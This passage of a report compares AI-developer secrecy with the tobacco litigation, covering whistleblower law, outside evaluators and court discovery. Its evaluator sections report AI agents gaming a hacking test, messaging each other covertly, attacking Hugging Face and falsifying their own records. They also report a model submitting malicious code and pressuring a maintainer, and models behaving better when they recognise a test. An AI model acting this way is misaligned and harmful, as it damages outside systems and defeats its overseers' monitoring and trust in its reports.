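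S. 1792 would fill several of California's gaps. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or a superior, and they would need only a reasonable belief that they were reporting one of three things:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
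- a security weakness that could let someone steal highly advanced AI technology.

Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have used the "substantial and specific danger" test for decades, and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. They apply it to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. If an employee had seen the risk in advance and warned a government body, it is unclear whether OpenAI could have fired that person under present federal law. SB 53 would have protected the employee only if they had reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. S. 1792 has no such minimum. Its clause on security weaknesses would also cover a warning like the one Leopold Aschenbrenner sent to OpenAI's board.

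The bill's (S. 1792) remedies are reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* places the bill in a series of laws for particular industries, including nuclear energy in 1978 and later airlines. The bill allows up to six years to sue, but employees could miss an earlier deadline. They must first complain to the Labor Department, and the airline law, whose procedure the bill borrows, sets a 90-day limit for that.

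Double back pay may also not cover a researcher's losses if it counts only salary. For example, a researcher who earns $400,000 in salary and $1.5 million in stock a year, and wins the job back after two years, would have lost $3.8 million. Doubling the lost salary gives $1.6 million, which is $2.2 million short unless the court also compensates for the stock.

Gitau and colleagues worry most about the words "failure to appropriately respond." They argue that an employee would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response to it, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. The objection is fair but somewhat overstated, because the employee would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. The wording is more likely to hurt someone who reports a danger on the day it appears, before the company has had time to respond.

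Gitau and colleagues also object that the bill does not cover violations of state law, so an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would have to rely on California's protection. They add that it leaves out staff of outside evaluators who test a model under a partnership with the developer. They propose a fine of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. They also want courts to presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, and they want public disclosure protected when official channels have failed. LawAI views the bill more favorably, judging that it meets almost all the criteria the institute had set out for AI whistleblower legislation.

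The Senate sent S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day it was introduced. Thirteen months later, Grassley and Coons tried to add similar protections to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 shows that they submitted amendment 6115. The Senate ordered it and hundreds of other amendments "to lie on the table," meaning that senators could take them up later but had not voted on them. Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment's terms nearly identical to those of S. 1792. They say it added contractors, but S. 1792 already covered contractors.

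By mid-October, the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Amendment 6115 could become law only if the Senate adopted it or negotiators put it in the final text. Neither appears to have happened by early December 2026, and S. 1792 does not appear to have passed on its own.

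The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a discussion draft dated June 2, contains a third version in Section 113, "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers." The draft also covers transparency and independent audits. Sayidali and colleagues consider it a step forward but rank Grassley's bill as the strongest proposal. Because a discussion draft comes before a formal bill, this version was the furthest of the three from becoming law. If a final version overrode state AI laws, Californians could gain the federal protection but lose SB 53's, including the quick court order to restore a job.

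A narrower bill, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, has moved faster. The Senate passed it without objection on May 21, 2026, according to the floor record on congress.wiki (2026). It would amend the law on defense contractors to protect employees when a federal official orders the retaliation. Newsroom America reported that a whistleblower bill with that title was listed for the House floor on November 30. The bill could help an AI developer's employee if, for instance, a Pentagon official pressed the company to punish them for warning about a military system.

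### The invented example under each law

In the earlier example, a developer's model took harmful actions in 40 of 1,000 trials. Suppose that in those 40 trials the model broke into other computer systems without being asked, and that the company released it and published nothing about the result. Staff reasonably believe that one such attack on a hospital network could seriously injure 20 people. In a second version of the example, they believe it could seriously injure 200.

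The table covers people who work for a large developer, in a place where the law applies, and who report to a government body the law accepts. The product engineer has no safety duties. The contractor is a self-employed tester.

| Law | People at risk in one attack | Safety researcher | Product engineer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, danger clause | 20 | No | No | No |
| SB 53, danger clause | 200 | Yes | Probably not | No |
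| California section 1102.5 | 20 | Only if the company broke some law | Only if the company broke some law | No |
| California section 1102.5 | 200 | Probably, because the company hid a result it had to publish | Probably, for the same reason | No |
| New York section 740 | 20 or 200 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | 20 or 200 | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| EU directive | 20 or 200 | Yes, if hiding the result may breach the AI Act | Same | Same |
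| Securities laws | 20 or 200 | Only if the company misled investors | Same | Uncertain |
| Federal contractor laws | 20 or 200 | Probably, if the developer has a federal contract | Same | Uncertain |
| S. 1792 (not law) | 20 or 200 | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Same | Same |

An employee in California who knows about the 20-person danger has the least protection. The risk is too small to count as catastrophic, so the company may have broken no publication rule, and in that case state law doesn't protect even a safety researcher. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so many of the people likely to see such a result are in this position. A colleague in the same job in a New York office would have much better protection.

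Passing the result to a safety researcher is risky for the engineer, unless the engineer reasonably believes that the company has also broken a law. SB 53's danger clause protects disclosures by covered employees, so it would protect a researcher who went to the attorney general but probably not the engineer who told the researcher.

Although the company marked the report as privileged, an employee could describe the 40 runs to the attorney general, since privilege does not cover underlying facts. But handing over the report itself would probably start a dispute about whether the employee had the right to do so.

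### Would Williams and Wigand have been protected?

Merrell Williams would probably have had no claim under any of these laws. His law firm laid him off before it learned about the copies, so the layoff could not have been retaliation for them. The firm instead hurt him with its lawsuit and the court orders that came with it. His lawyer's demand for money looked more like an attempt to settle a claim than a report of wrongdoing, and the papers went to a private lawyer before they reached Congress.

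SB 53 would not protect today's equivalent of the tobacco paralegal, someone working at an outside firm that defends an AI developer, because the firm is not a frontier developer. Sarbanes-Oxley might help if the developer were a public company, since it also covers contractors' employees. But a paralegal who carried privileged files home for four years would face strong arguments that the law did not protect taking them. S. 1792 protects only "lawful" acts. Whistleblower law would therefore still do little to encourage a leak like the most productive one in the tobacco case.

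Jeffrey Wigand's case is more mixed, because he disclosed different things to different people. He testified that before Brown & Williamson fired him, he had objected inside the company to coumarin, an additive he considered dangerous. If he had held the same kind of post at an AI developer in California today, he would probably be a covered employee, and his superiors would be proper recipients. But a slow poison that harms customers one at a time does not cause a single incident with more than 50 victims, so to be protected he would have to show that the company had broken a law. He would have a much stronger case under New York's test or S. 1792's.

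His secret meetings with the head of the Food and Drug Administration would have a good chance of protection almost everywhere, since the agency is a federal authority. The American laws would not protect the *60 Minutes* interview. Brown & Williamson could still sue him for breaking his confidentiality agreement, and a network's lawyers might still worry that the network had induced him to break it. Under the EU directive, he could argue that he had gone to the authorities first and that they had not acted in time. His testimony in Mississippi's lawsuit would be more likely to be protected than the interview, because S. 1792 protects people who testify in court actions brought by law enforcement agencies, and a state attorney general's office could claim to be one.

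### Complaints so far

California has not yet published figures on complaints under SB 53. Starting January 1, 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual summary, anonymized and aggregated, of the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed. It will leave out complaints that stayed inside a company or went only to a federal agency. A low number of reports could mean that developers have little to hide, that employees do not trust the law, or that they do not know whether it covers them.

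Early cases under Sarbanes-Oxley suggest how much that last uncertainty can matter. Gitau and colleagues report that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Act were dismissed, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress closed that gap in 2010, eight years after it passed the Act. California's term "covered employee" could lead to a similar run of failed claims, and a researcher deciding in 2027 whether to report a hidden finding would have to act before the courts had settled what the term means.

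## Disclosure by rival companies and outside evaluators

Whistleblower laws protect individuals, but a company can also reveal what its industry is hiding, and it has its own files and lawyers. Liggett, the maker of Chesterfield and L&M cigarettes, did this in the tobacco case.

### Why Liggett settled

Liggett doubted the industry's strategy from the start but kept its doubts private for decades. In 1954 it did not join the other large manufacturers in signing "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers," which challenged the link between smoking and lung cancer and promised independent research. British scientists who toured the industry in 1958 reported that Liggett doubted the sincerity of the joint research committee. In 1967 Liggett's research director, W.W. Bates Jr., wrote to the president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade group, that the industry's main efforts had been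 "other than scientific." These papers appear in *Report of Special Master* by Gehan, the lawyer whom the Minnesota court appointed to examine the companies' claims of privilege.

By the mid-1990s Liggett was also nearly insolvent. Bennett LeBow, who controlled the company, said at the Minnesota trial in February 1998 that it had lost money in 1996 and roughly broken even in 1997, and that its debts exceeded its assets by about $150 million, AP reported. He put its share of the US cigarette market at about 1.5 percent. Minnesota and its fellow plaintiff, a health insurer, were claiming $1.77 billion plus punitive damages. Liggett's 1.5 percent of the $1.77 billion would have been about $27 million, but the plaintiffs alleged a conspiracy, and a court can hold each member of a conspiracy liable for the whole sum.

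The company settled in two rounds, the first in March 1996 with five states and with lawyers for a proposed national class of smokers. Until then, according to a law review article that Ciresi and colleagues quote, the industry had never paid anything to settle a smoker's claim. LeBow had another motive for settling. He was trying to make RJR Nabisco separate its food business from its cigarette business, and a cheap settlement made tobacco lawsuits look less frightening to RJR Nabisco's shareholders.

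The second round, in March 1997, covered many more states, including Minnesota. Liggett promised them 25 percent of its pre-tax income each year. It acknowledged that smoking causes lung cancer and other diseases, that nicotine is addictive, and that the industry had marketed cigarettes to minors. It also agreed to provide witnesses and documents, including papers from meetings of the industry's lawyers.

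LeBow conceded under cross-examination that Liggett might pay nothing, because it owed a quarter of its income and might not have any. The states gave up little, since Liggett could not have paid a large judgment. The admissions about disease added nothing to the science, although other manufacturers would have found it harder to deny the danger to a jury after Liggett had conceded it. The lawyers' papers could reveal much more than the admissions did.

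### Why it could not hand over the shared papers

A client normally loses attorney-client privilege by showing a confidential document to an outsider. Joint-defense privilege is an exception that lets lawyers for parties with a common legal interest exchange confidential material without their opponents being able to obtain it.

A company that changes sides cannot give up this privilege alone. Gehan found that the cigarette makers had run a joint defense since at least 1954, and that it needed no written agreement. It also covered legal advice about regulation and legislation. Liggett was therefore free to release legal advice that it had kept to itself, but not confidential papers that the companies' lawyers had shared. Some of the best evidence against Liggett came from its own general counsel, James Dobbins, who had sworn in June 1996, three months after the first settlement, that Liggett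 took part in the joint defense.

As soon as Liggett announced the 1997 deal, the other manufacturers went to court in North Carolina and won a temporary order against releasing the shared papers. Liggett gave the disputed documents to courts under seal, and many became public only after the Minnesota court applied the crime-fraud exception.

### Would an AI developer do the same?

Liggett was weak, it shared the other companies' legal liability and secrets, and the states could offer it something in return for its help. AI developers only partly meet these conditions.

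A developer that has fallen behind and is running out of cash is more likely to disclose hidden findings, as Liggett did, than one that is merely unprofitable. LeBow expected Liggett to be out of business in 20 or 30 years, whereas investors fund unprofitable AI developers because they expect large profits later. A company with those prospects has a lot to lose by admitting that it hid a danger. If a failing developer went bankrupt and a trustee took over, the trustee could waive the company's attorney-client privilege under a 1985 Supreme Court ruling, *CFTC v. Weintraub*. A trustee's job is to recover money for creditors, so the trustee might well trade old files for a plaintiff's agreement to drop a claim.

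AI developers mostly don't share liability for harm. The states sued the cigarette makers together over the same illnesses, but someone harmed by one developer's model normally has no claim against its competitors. That could change if plaintiffs had grounds to allege that several developers had agreed to hide safety findings.

The states could reward Liggett because they already had lawsuits to settle. There is no similar group of lawsuits accusing AI developers of jointly hiding a safety finding. A government could use an approach from antitrust law to create an incentive without waiting for one company to fail. The US Justice Department offers immunity from criminal charges to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses, and a state could offer similar treatment to the first developer that reports a joint concealment. This would not help reveal a finding that only one company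 knew about.

### What developers know about each other

The cigarette makers knew a lot about one another's research. A 1970 memo by a British American Tobacco scientist, which Gehan cites, describes a "tacit agreement" not to do biological research in-house. Philip Morris's president complained when the company learned that R.J. Reynolds was doing some, and Reynolds abruptly closed the section doing the work.

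AI developers seem to know much less about each other's unpublished results. Their most open exchange was in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models with some safeguards relaxed. Both published their results that August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. These results were unwelcome to the company whose models were tested, but they came from new tests of products already available to customers, not from findings that company had hidden.

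The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, provides a more private channel. In 2025 its members agreed to warn one another about certain flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. A member that published a competitor's warning would probably not receive many more, so the exchange does little to inform the public directly. But it leaves copies of the warnings at more companies, where a later subpoena might reach them. The companies might claim joint-defense privilege over an exchange that lawyers organized to prepare for shared legal trouble, but a technical warning from one safety team to another would be harder to protect.

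Employees also carry knowledge between companies, as Jacob Coxon and Todor Markov did when they moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. But employees who move still owe their old employer confidentiality, and it could sue the new employer over trade secrets if the new employer used the information.

Contractors may be a better source than competitors. Claude models broke into real outside systems during four cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic reports that the same outside partner built all four. A firm that builds tests for several developers could notice a problem those developers share, although its contracts would probably stop it from saying so.

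No developer is known to have exposed a safety finding that another had hidden. A company could gain customers by showing that a competitor's model was dangerous, but it would also invite scrutiny of its own models, which often have similar faults.

### Outside evaluators and their terms

The closest tobacco counterpart to an outside evaluator is the industry's own research council, but the comparison is loose. The council paid for outside research; it did not inspect the companies' files and publish what they contained. The "Frank Statement" had promised a board of scientists with no interest in the cigarette business, but according to a 1978 Philip Morris memo, an industry lawyer privately described the council as a "shield." A handwritten note believed to be by Addison Yeaman, who became the council's chairman, called it the "best and cheapest insurance the tobacco industry can buy."

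METR inspects developers' internal evidence. It took no payment from OpenAI or Anthropic for the company reviews in the table below, but it did accept free use of their models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own tests. The terms of access determine how much of what either organization sees can become public.

| Review | Who gave access | Who could edit or stop publication |
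|---|---|---|
| METR on the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | OpenAI, for six days on site | OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR could describe the scope and terms |
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic, to its internal risk report only | Anthropic could edit the review or veto it |
| METR on the speed of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Anthropic, for eleven weeks | Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
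| UK institute on Claude Mythos 5, August and October 2026 | Anthropic supplied the model, and the institute ran the test | The two do not appear to have published their terms |

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. Agents assigned those programs began looking for ways to cheat.

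METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did next. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they shared a system for installing software packages. One agent found it could leave messages there by creating folders. About 1,200 agents joined this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their records and fail any that had cheated. About 700 attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some also practiced falsifying their own records, and METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

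OpenAI had announced the break-in itself, but people outside the company had badly underestimated its scale. They had believed that one or two agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI published its own account on the same day as METR. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI acknowledges that the outside assessment informed its analysis, so it is hard to say how much the company would have published alone. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI still had not disclosed some matters.

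The investigators got better access because they complained about gaps. On their first visit, in late July, two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out in its drafts what was missing, OpenAI invited them back twice and added 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search. METR then picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each to an agent in its files. It concluded that the agents in its files accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Because of the earlier gaps, METR had thought until the third visit that "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project, when it was the name of an agent that had organized much of the work.

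OpenAI limited METR's public report to thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private report had more than 100. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how it had trained the main model. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

The agreed scope kept more from the public than the redactions did. OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides settled on seven questions, all about the agents and the test. These left out:

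- the unauthorized message boards that agents had used during training since May;
- the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13;
- whether agents had used the same board to attack anyone else;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs worked.

OpenAI had itself described the first two at a security conference. But evidence of the company's own failings, such as the two employees' warnings about poor monitoring, would most likely come from questions about safeguards.

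METR also wrote that harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this concern had influenced its judgment calls in drafting and in negotiating redactions. It stood by its conclusions. An investigator that depends on future invitations is under some pressure to be lenient, even if developers don't ask for leniency.

### What the reviews of Anthropic added

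Nikola Jurkovic, Tim Hua and Beth Barnes of METR read the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which contained examples that the public version left out. After reading them, they thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

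The public learned that the hidden evidence was a reason to have less confidence in the monitoring, but not what that evidence was. This was a real disclosure, because someone who read only Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) would have trusted the monitoring too much. But a company can easily dispute such a disclosure, since outsiders cannot judge the examples. A plaintiff or legislator would at least know to ask for them.

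METR's work on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research exposed a smaller gap between the public and private versions of a report. The public version said that AI had made the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and the company thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was accurate as a central estimate, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it omitted how close the estimate was to two.

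METR then made its own estimate of a related quantity, how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the rate was around twice what it had been, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

An evaluator's criticism can also lead a company to disclose more evidence, though not necessarily to the public. In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic then provided a private supplement that included an internal review and some monitoring results. METR issued a revised review and expected Anthropic to change the public report to match.

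Preparing files for outside evaluators can also lead a company to search its own records more thoroughly. Anthropic's staff came across the overlooked January break-in while gathering files for METR. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and reported finding no further incidents of similar or greater severity.

### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute obtained evidence through its own testing and did not need a developer to hand it over. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on, and the model was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. The institute said the episode caused no harm.

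*X-Risk Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from X-Risk Daily, covered the institute's first report in mid-August. Anthropic assessed its own incidents in September but left this one for later. The institute then replayed the scenario and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may partly reflect their recognizing a test. In its own October assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

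The institute disclosed its own embarrassing mistake as well as a fault in Anthropic's model. Anthropic could not have kept the incident secret without the institute's cooperation. But Anthropic could refuse to supply the next model, because British law does not require developers to submit to these tests.

### How far evaluators depend on the company

METR's position has become stronger in some respects. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder reports that the report documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. METR thus knows some of the secrets of four competitors, as the tobacco industry's lawyers did. It wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public evidence METR could publish. A developer could release its own material without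 the other three's agreement, whereas the cigarette makers needed each other's agreement to release their shared papers.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff members company computers, desks and almost the same access to internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Dario Amodei had compared such evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks.

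*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges adds that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. METR has published criticisms of Anthropic, which is evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR works by invitation and lacks the legal powers of bank supervisors. Compulsory audits would change that. Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them, and OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October has made such conversations riskier.

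In the invented example, where the model took a harmful action in 4 percent of the trials, an evaluator who saw only a risk report that omitted the trials would learn nothing about them. An evaluator who could run the model 100 times under the same conditions would have about a 98 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful action, if the runs were independent. But the evaluator would have to think of testing those conditions, and the model might behave better if it recognized the test. If the company never releases the model, the evaluator also needs permission to run it. METR could not run the model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

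## How the Minnesota lawsuit opened the tobacco files

An outside evaluator sees a company's records only if the company allows it, but a court can order the company to hand them over. This power helped plaintiffs little in the forty years after the first smoker sued in 1954. Minnesota and its co-plaintiff, the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, then spent nearly four years forcing the tobacco companies to hand over about 35 million pages.

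The fullest account is by Ciresi and colleagues, the plaintiffs' lawyers. They take their dates and figures largely from court records, but they also chose which documents to quote. McDermott (2002), a lawyer for the defendant R.J. Reynolds, gives similar figures for the size of the case in *The Assault on the Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product Doctrine*, but thinks the court treated the companies unfairly.

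### Why the earlier lawsuits failed

Many smokers' lawyers worked alone, and the tobacco companies tried to make them run out of money. The companies resisted every request for documents, so a plaintiff needed a hearing and a court order to get even basic papers. They questioned plaintiffs at great length and took dozens of depositions from minor witnesses around the country, often in the last days before trial. Protective orders also forced each new plaintiff to start discovery again.

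In the 1980s the companies also changed their main argument. They had won the early cases by denying that smoking caused cancer, but now they said that everybody knew the risks and that smokers had chosen freely. Proof that the companies considered nicotine addictive would have badly damaged this defense. A Tobacco Institute employee wrote in 1980 that the industry's lawyers regarded addiction as "the most potent weapon" an opposing attorney could have.

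The first major disclosure came in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, a New Jersey case in which a pretrial ruling made the industry release thousands of pages of confidential papers. In *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*, Walburn (1999), who was one of Minnesota's lawyers, puts the total from *Cipollone* and other 1980s cases at about 1.7 million pages.

The companion case, *Haines v. Liggett Group*, was the first to challenge the companies' claims of privilege. It concerned 1,500 documents, many of them about research that industry lawyers had commissioned. Mulderig's *Tobacco cases may be only the tip of the iceberg*, which takes the defense's side, reports that a magistrate judge rejected the allegation of fraud and would have upheld privilege for all but six of the documents. In 1992 Judge H. Lee Sarokin disagreed. He found preliminary evidence that the companies had used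 privilege to hide unfavorable research, and wrote that the industry "may be the king of concealment and disinformation."

A federal appeals court vacated Sarokin's ruling because he had broken the rules for reviewing a magistrate's decision, and it removed him from the case because of his remarks about the industry. The court did not clear the companies of fraud, but the plaintiffs could not afford to continue. Their law firm asked to withdraw in 1993, after ten years of tobacco litigation and before any court had settled the companies' claims of privilege.

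### Starting again in Minnesota

Minnesota and Blue Cross sued the tobacco companies in August 1994, in a case heard by Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick. They wanted to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. The companies' defense that smokers had chosen to smoke worked less well against them, because neither plaintiff had made that choice. They could also afford a long case.

The companies first offered only the documents they had already produced in other lawsuits. Many lawyers thought this would be enough, given the New Jersey papers and Merrell Williams's leak. A legal scholar had written in 1992 that new lawsuits were unlikely to unearth "egregious evidence of a cover-up." Minnesota refused the offer, and the page counts in Ciresi and colleagues show how much it would have missed:

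| Company | Pages produced before the Minnesota case | Pages produced in it |
|---|---|---|
| Brown & Williamson | 1,350 | More than 4 million |
| Philip Morris | About 140,000 | More than 6 million |
| British American Tobacco group | None | Several million |
| All defendants | Several million | About 35 million |

Williams had leaked 4,000 pages, about three times as many as Brown & Williamson had produced in four decades of litigation, but a tiny fraction of what the company held.

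The plaintiffs repeatedly had to ask the court to enforce their requests. The companies' lawyers said they did not understand terms such as "addictive" and "document destruction policies." When the pages arrived, many were useless, including thousands about tobacco beetles. Walburn says her team read the collection one page at a time and copied 1 to 2 percent of it, which would be 350,000 to 700,000 pages.

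### The companies' own indices

After *Cipollone*, the companies' lawyers began to index every document on smoking and health. Reynolds said it had spent $90 million on its index. Minnesota wanted the indexes because they would show which documents existed, including those no opponent had seen.

The companies first claimed to have no index of the kind the court had ordered them to produce. They then argued that their indices were work product because lawyers had compiled them for litigation. In November 1995 Fitzpatrick ordered them to hand over the factual entries, such as each document's date, author, recipients and title, but let them black out anything that reflected a lawyer's judgment. He reasoned that Minnesota had a substantial need for these entries and no reasonable alternative. He calculated that five lawyers reading a page a minute, twelve hours a day and five days a week, would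 need nine years to get through the nine million pages then expected.

The companies appealed to Minnesota's two higher courts and to the US Supreme Court, and lost each time. The dispute lasted sixteen months and required eight orders from Fitzpatrick. McDermott objects that the plaintiffs got for free the indexing that had cost the companies tens of millions of dollars. This is a reasonable complaint about who should have paid, but without an index a company can hide the important pages among millions of others.

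The companies' affiliates held some of the papers. *Minnesota v. Philip Morris, Inc* (Imwinkelried and McCall, 1999) describes how Philip Morris bought INBIFO, a German laboratory, in 1970, sent the lab's written reports back to Germany and kept no copies. In March 1997 Judge Fitzpatrick ordered the company to produce its affiliates' papers and called its failure to search for them "an egregious attempt to hide information."

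American Tobacco never fully obeyed a similar order. The court imposed penalties totaling $500,000 on American Tobacco and Brown & Williamson, which had bought it. Fitzpatrick also told the jury that it could assume the missing research was unfavorable. A company with something very damaging in its files may have been better off accepting these consequences than handing the files over.

### Scientific research in the lawyers' files

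The companies eventually claimed privilege for more than 230,000 documents. They had to list each one in a log with its author, recipients and subject, but the descriptions often gave almost no detail. Reynolds described more than 6,800 documents with phrases such as "scientific research" and "smoking and health issues." Minnesota could still learn from the logs that about 19,000 of Reynolds's entries, about 40 percent, concerned scientific research into smoking and health, and that Philip Morris's top scientists had written or received more than 5,000 of the documents it listed.

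Minnesota argued that the companies had routed research through lawyers so they could later call it privileged. Reynolds, for example, withheld more than 2,500 reports by its scientist Frank Colby, saying he had written them as a consultant to its legal department. When Minnesota's lawyers asked Colby under oath whether he had really written them for the whole company, he answered that the work "was channeled through the lawyers."

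Industry lawyers also chose some of the studies that the companies' joint research council paid for. According to a Liggett document, the council's scientific director reviewed these proposals. If he liked one, it became a council "special project"; if not, it became a "lawyers' special project," and the companies claimed privilege for the results. Ciresi and colleagues say that the lawyers' projects were for research that might incriminate smoking. The Liggett document doesn't establish this, since a director may reject a proposal because it is poor science.

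There was stronger evidence that the companies steered research away from dangerous subjects. Gehan, the court's special master, cites an April 1980 letter from a Philip Morris research executive to a scientist at Lorillard, another cigarette maker. An attached list of "Subjects To Be Avoided" included new tests for whether a substance causes cancer and attempts to relate human disease to smoking.

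### The order of May 9, 1997

Liggett settled in March 1997 and gave up its own privilege. The other companies objected to the release of papers they had shared with Liggett, so Fitzpatrick had to decide which privilege claims were valid. He held two days of hearings in April and issued a 31-page order on May 9.

He concluded that a cigarette maker could not treat its safety research as legal advice. Sending a lawyer a copy of a laboratory report does not make the report legal advice. The report also isn't work product if the company needed it regardless of litigation, and manufacturers have a duty to keep up with the hazards of their products and warn customers whether or not anyone sues them. Imwinkelried and McCall explain that privilege exists to encourage people to do things they would not do without it, such as speaking frankly to a lawyer, so it isn't needed for research that a company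 had to do anyway.

Fitzpatrick also objected that the companies had advertised favorable studies while claiming privilege for studies that might be unfavorable. He wrote that any duty they had to disclose the hazards "cannot be eliminated by the assertion of attorney-client privilege," as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents*.

Some of the papers did contain real legal advice. To get those, Minnesota needed the crime-fraud exception, which works in four steps:

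1. The party that wants the documents offers enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe that they may reveal a crime or fraud. The judge may then read them in private.
2. That party makes a preliminary showing, called a prima facie case, that the client was committing or planning a crime or fraud and that the communications helped it or were closely related to it.
3. The client gets a chance to rebut this.
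4. If the rebuttal fails, the closely related documents lose their protection, including lawyers' opinions and papers shared under a joint defense.

The exception applies only to an ongoing or future crime or fraud. Someone who asks a lawyer how to deal with a past fraud may keep that conversation secret. The cigarette makers had trouble relying on this limit because they were still denying in court papers that smoking caused cancer.

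Minnesota based its allegation of fraud on the industry's public promises. In the "Frank Statement" of 1954, most of the companies had pledged support for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health," and a later advertisement said that the findings "are not secret." Minnesota presented evidence that the companies had meanwhile suppressed unfavorable research with their lawyers' help. The companies replied that Minnesota had to prove every element of fraud, including that people had relied on the false statements. Gehan rejected this, partly because Minnesota had also sued under consumer protection laws that require no proof of reliance. Imwinkelried and McCall think that he read the leading state precedent too broadly, but that the companies' conduct seemed to meet the stricter definition anyway.

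Fitzpatrick held that Minnesota had made its preliminary showing. He cautioned, according to the Los Angeles Times, that he had not found that anyone had committed a crime or fraud. Gehan later applied a higher standard than Minnesota law required, asking whether fraud was more likely than not.

### Sorting the documents by category

In May 1997 the companies were claiming privilege for about 150,000 documents. Fitzpatrick assumed that Gehan would need five minutes to find, read and classify each one. That came to 12,500 hours, or more than six years of full-time work. At the same speed, the final total of 230,000 documents would have taken over nine years.

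The companies wanted a ruling on every document and suggested that Gehan begin with about twenty. Brown & Williamson's lawyer told the court "we'll see" about the rest, for which he had no plan.

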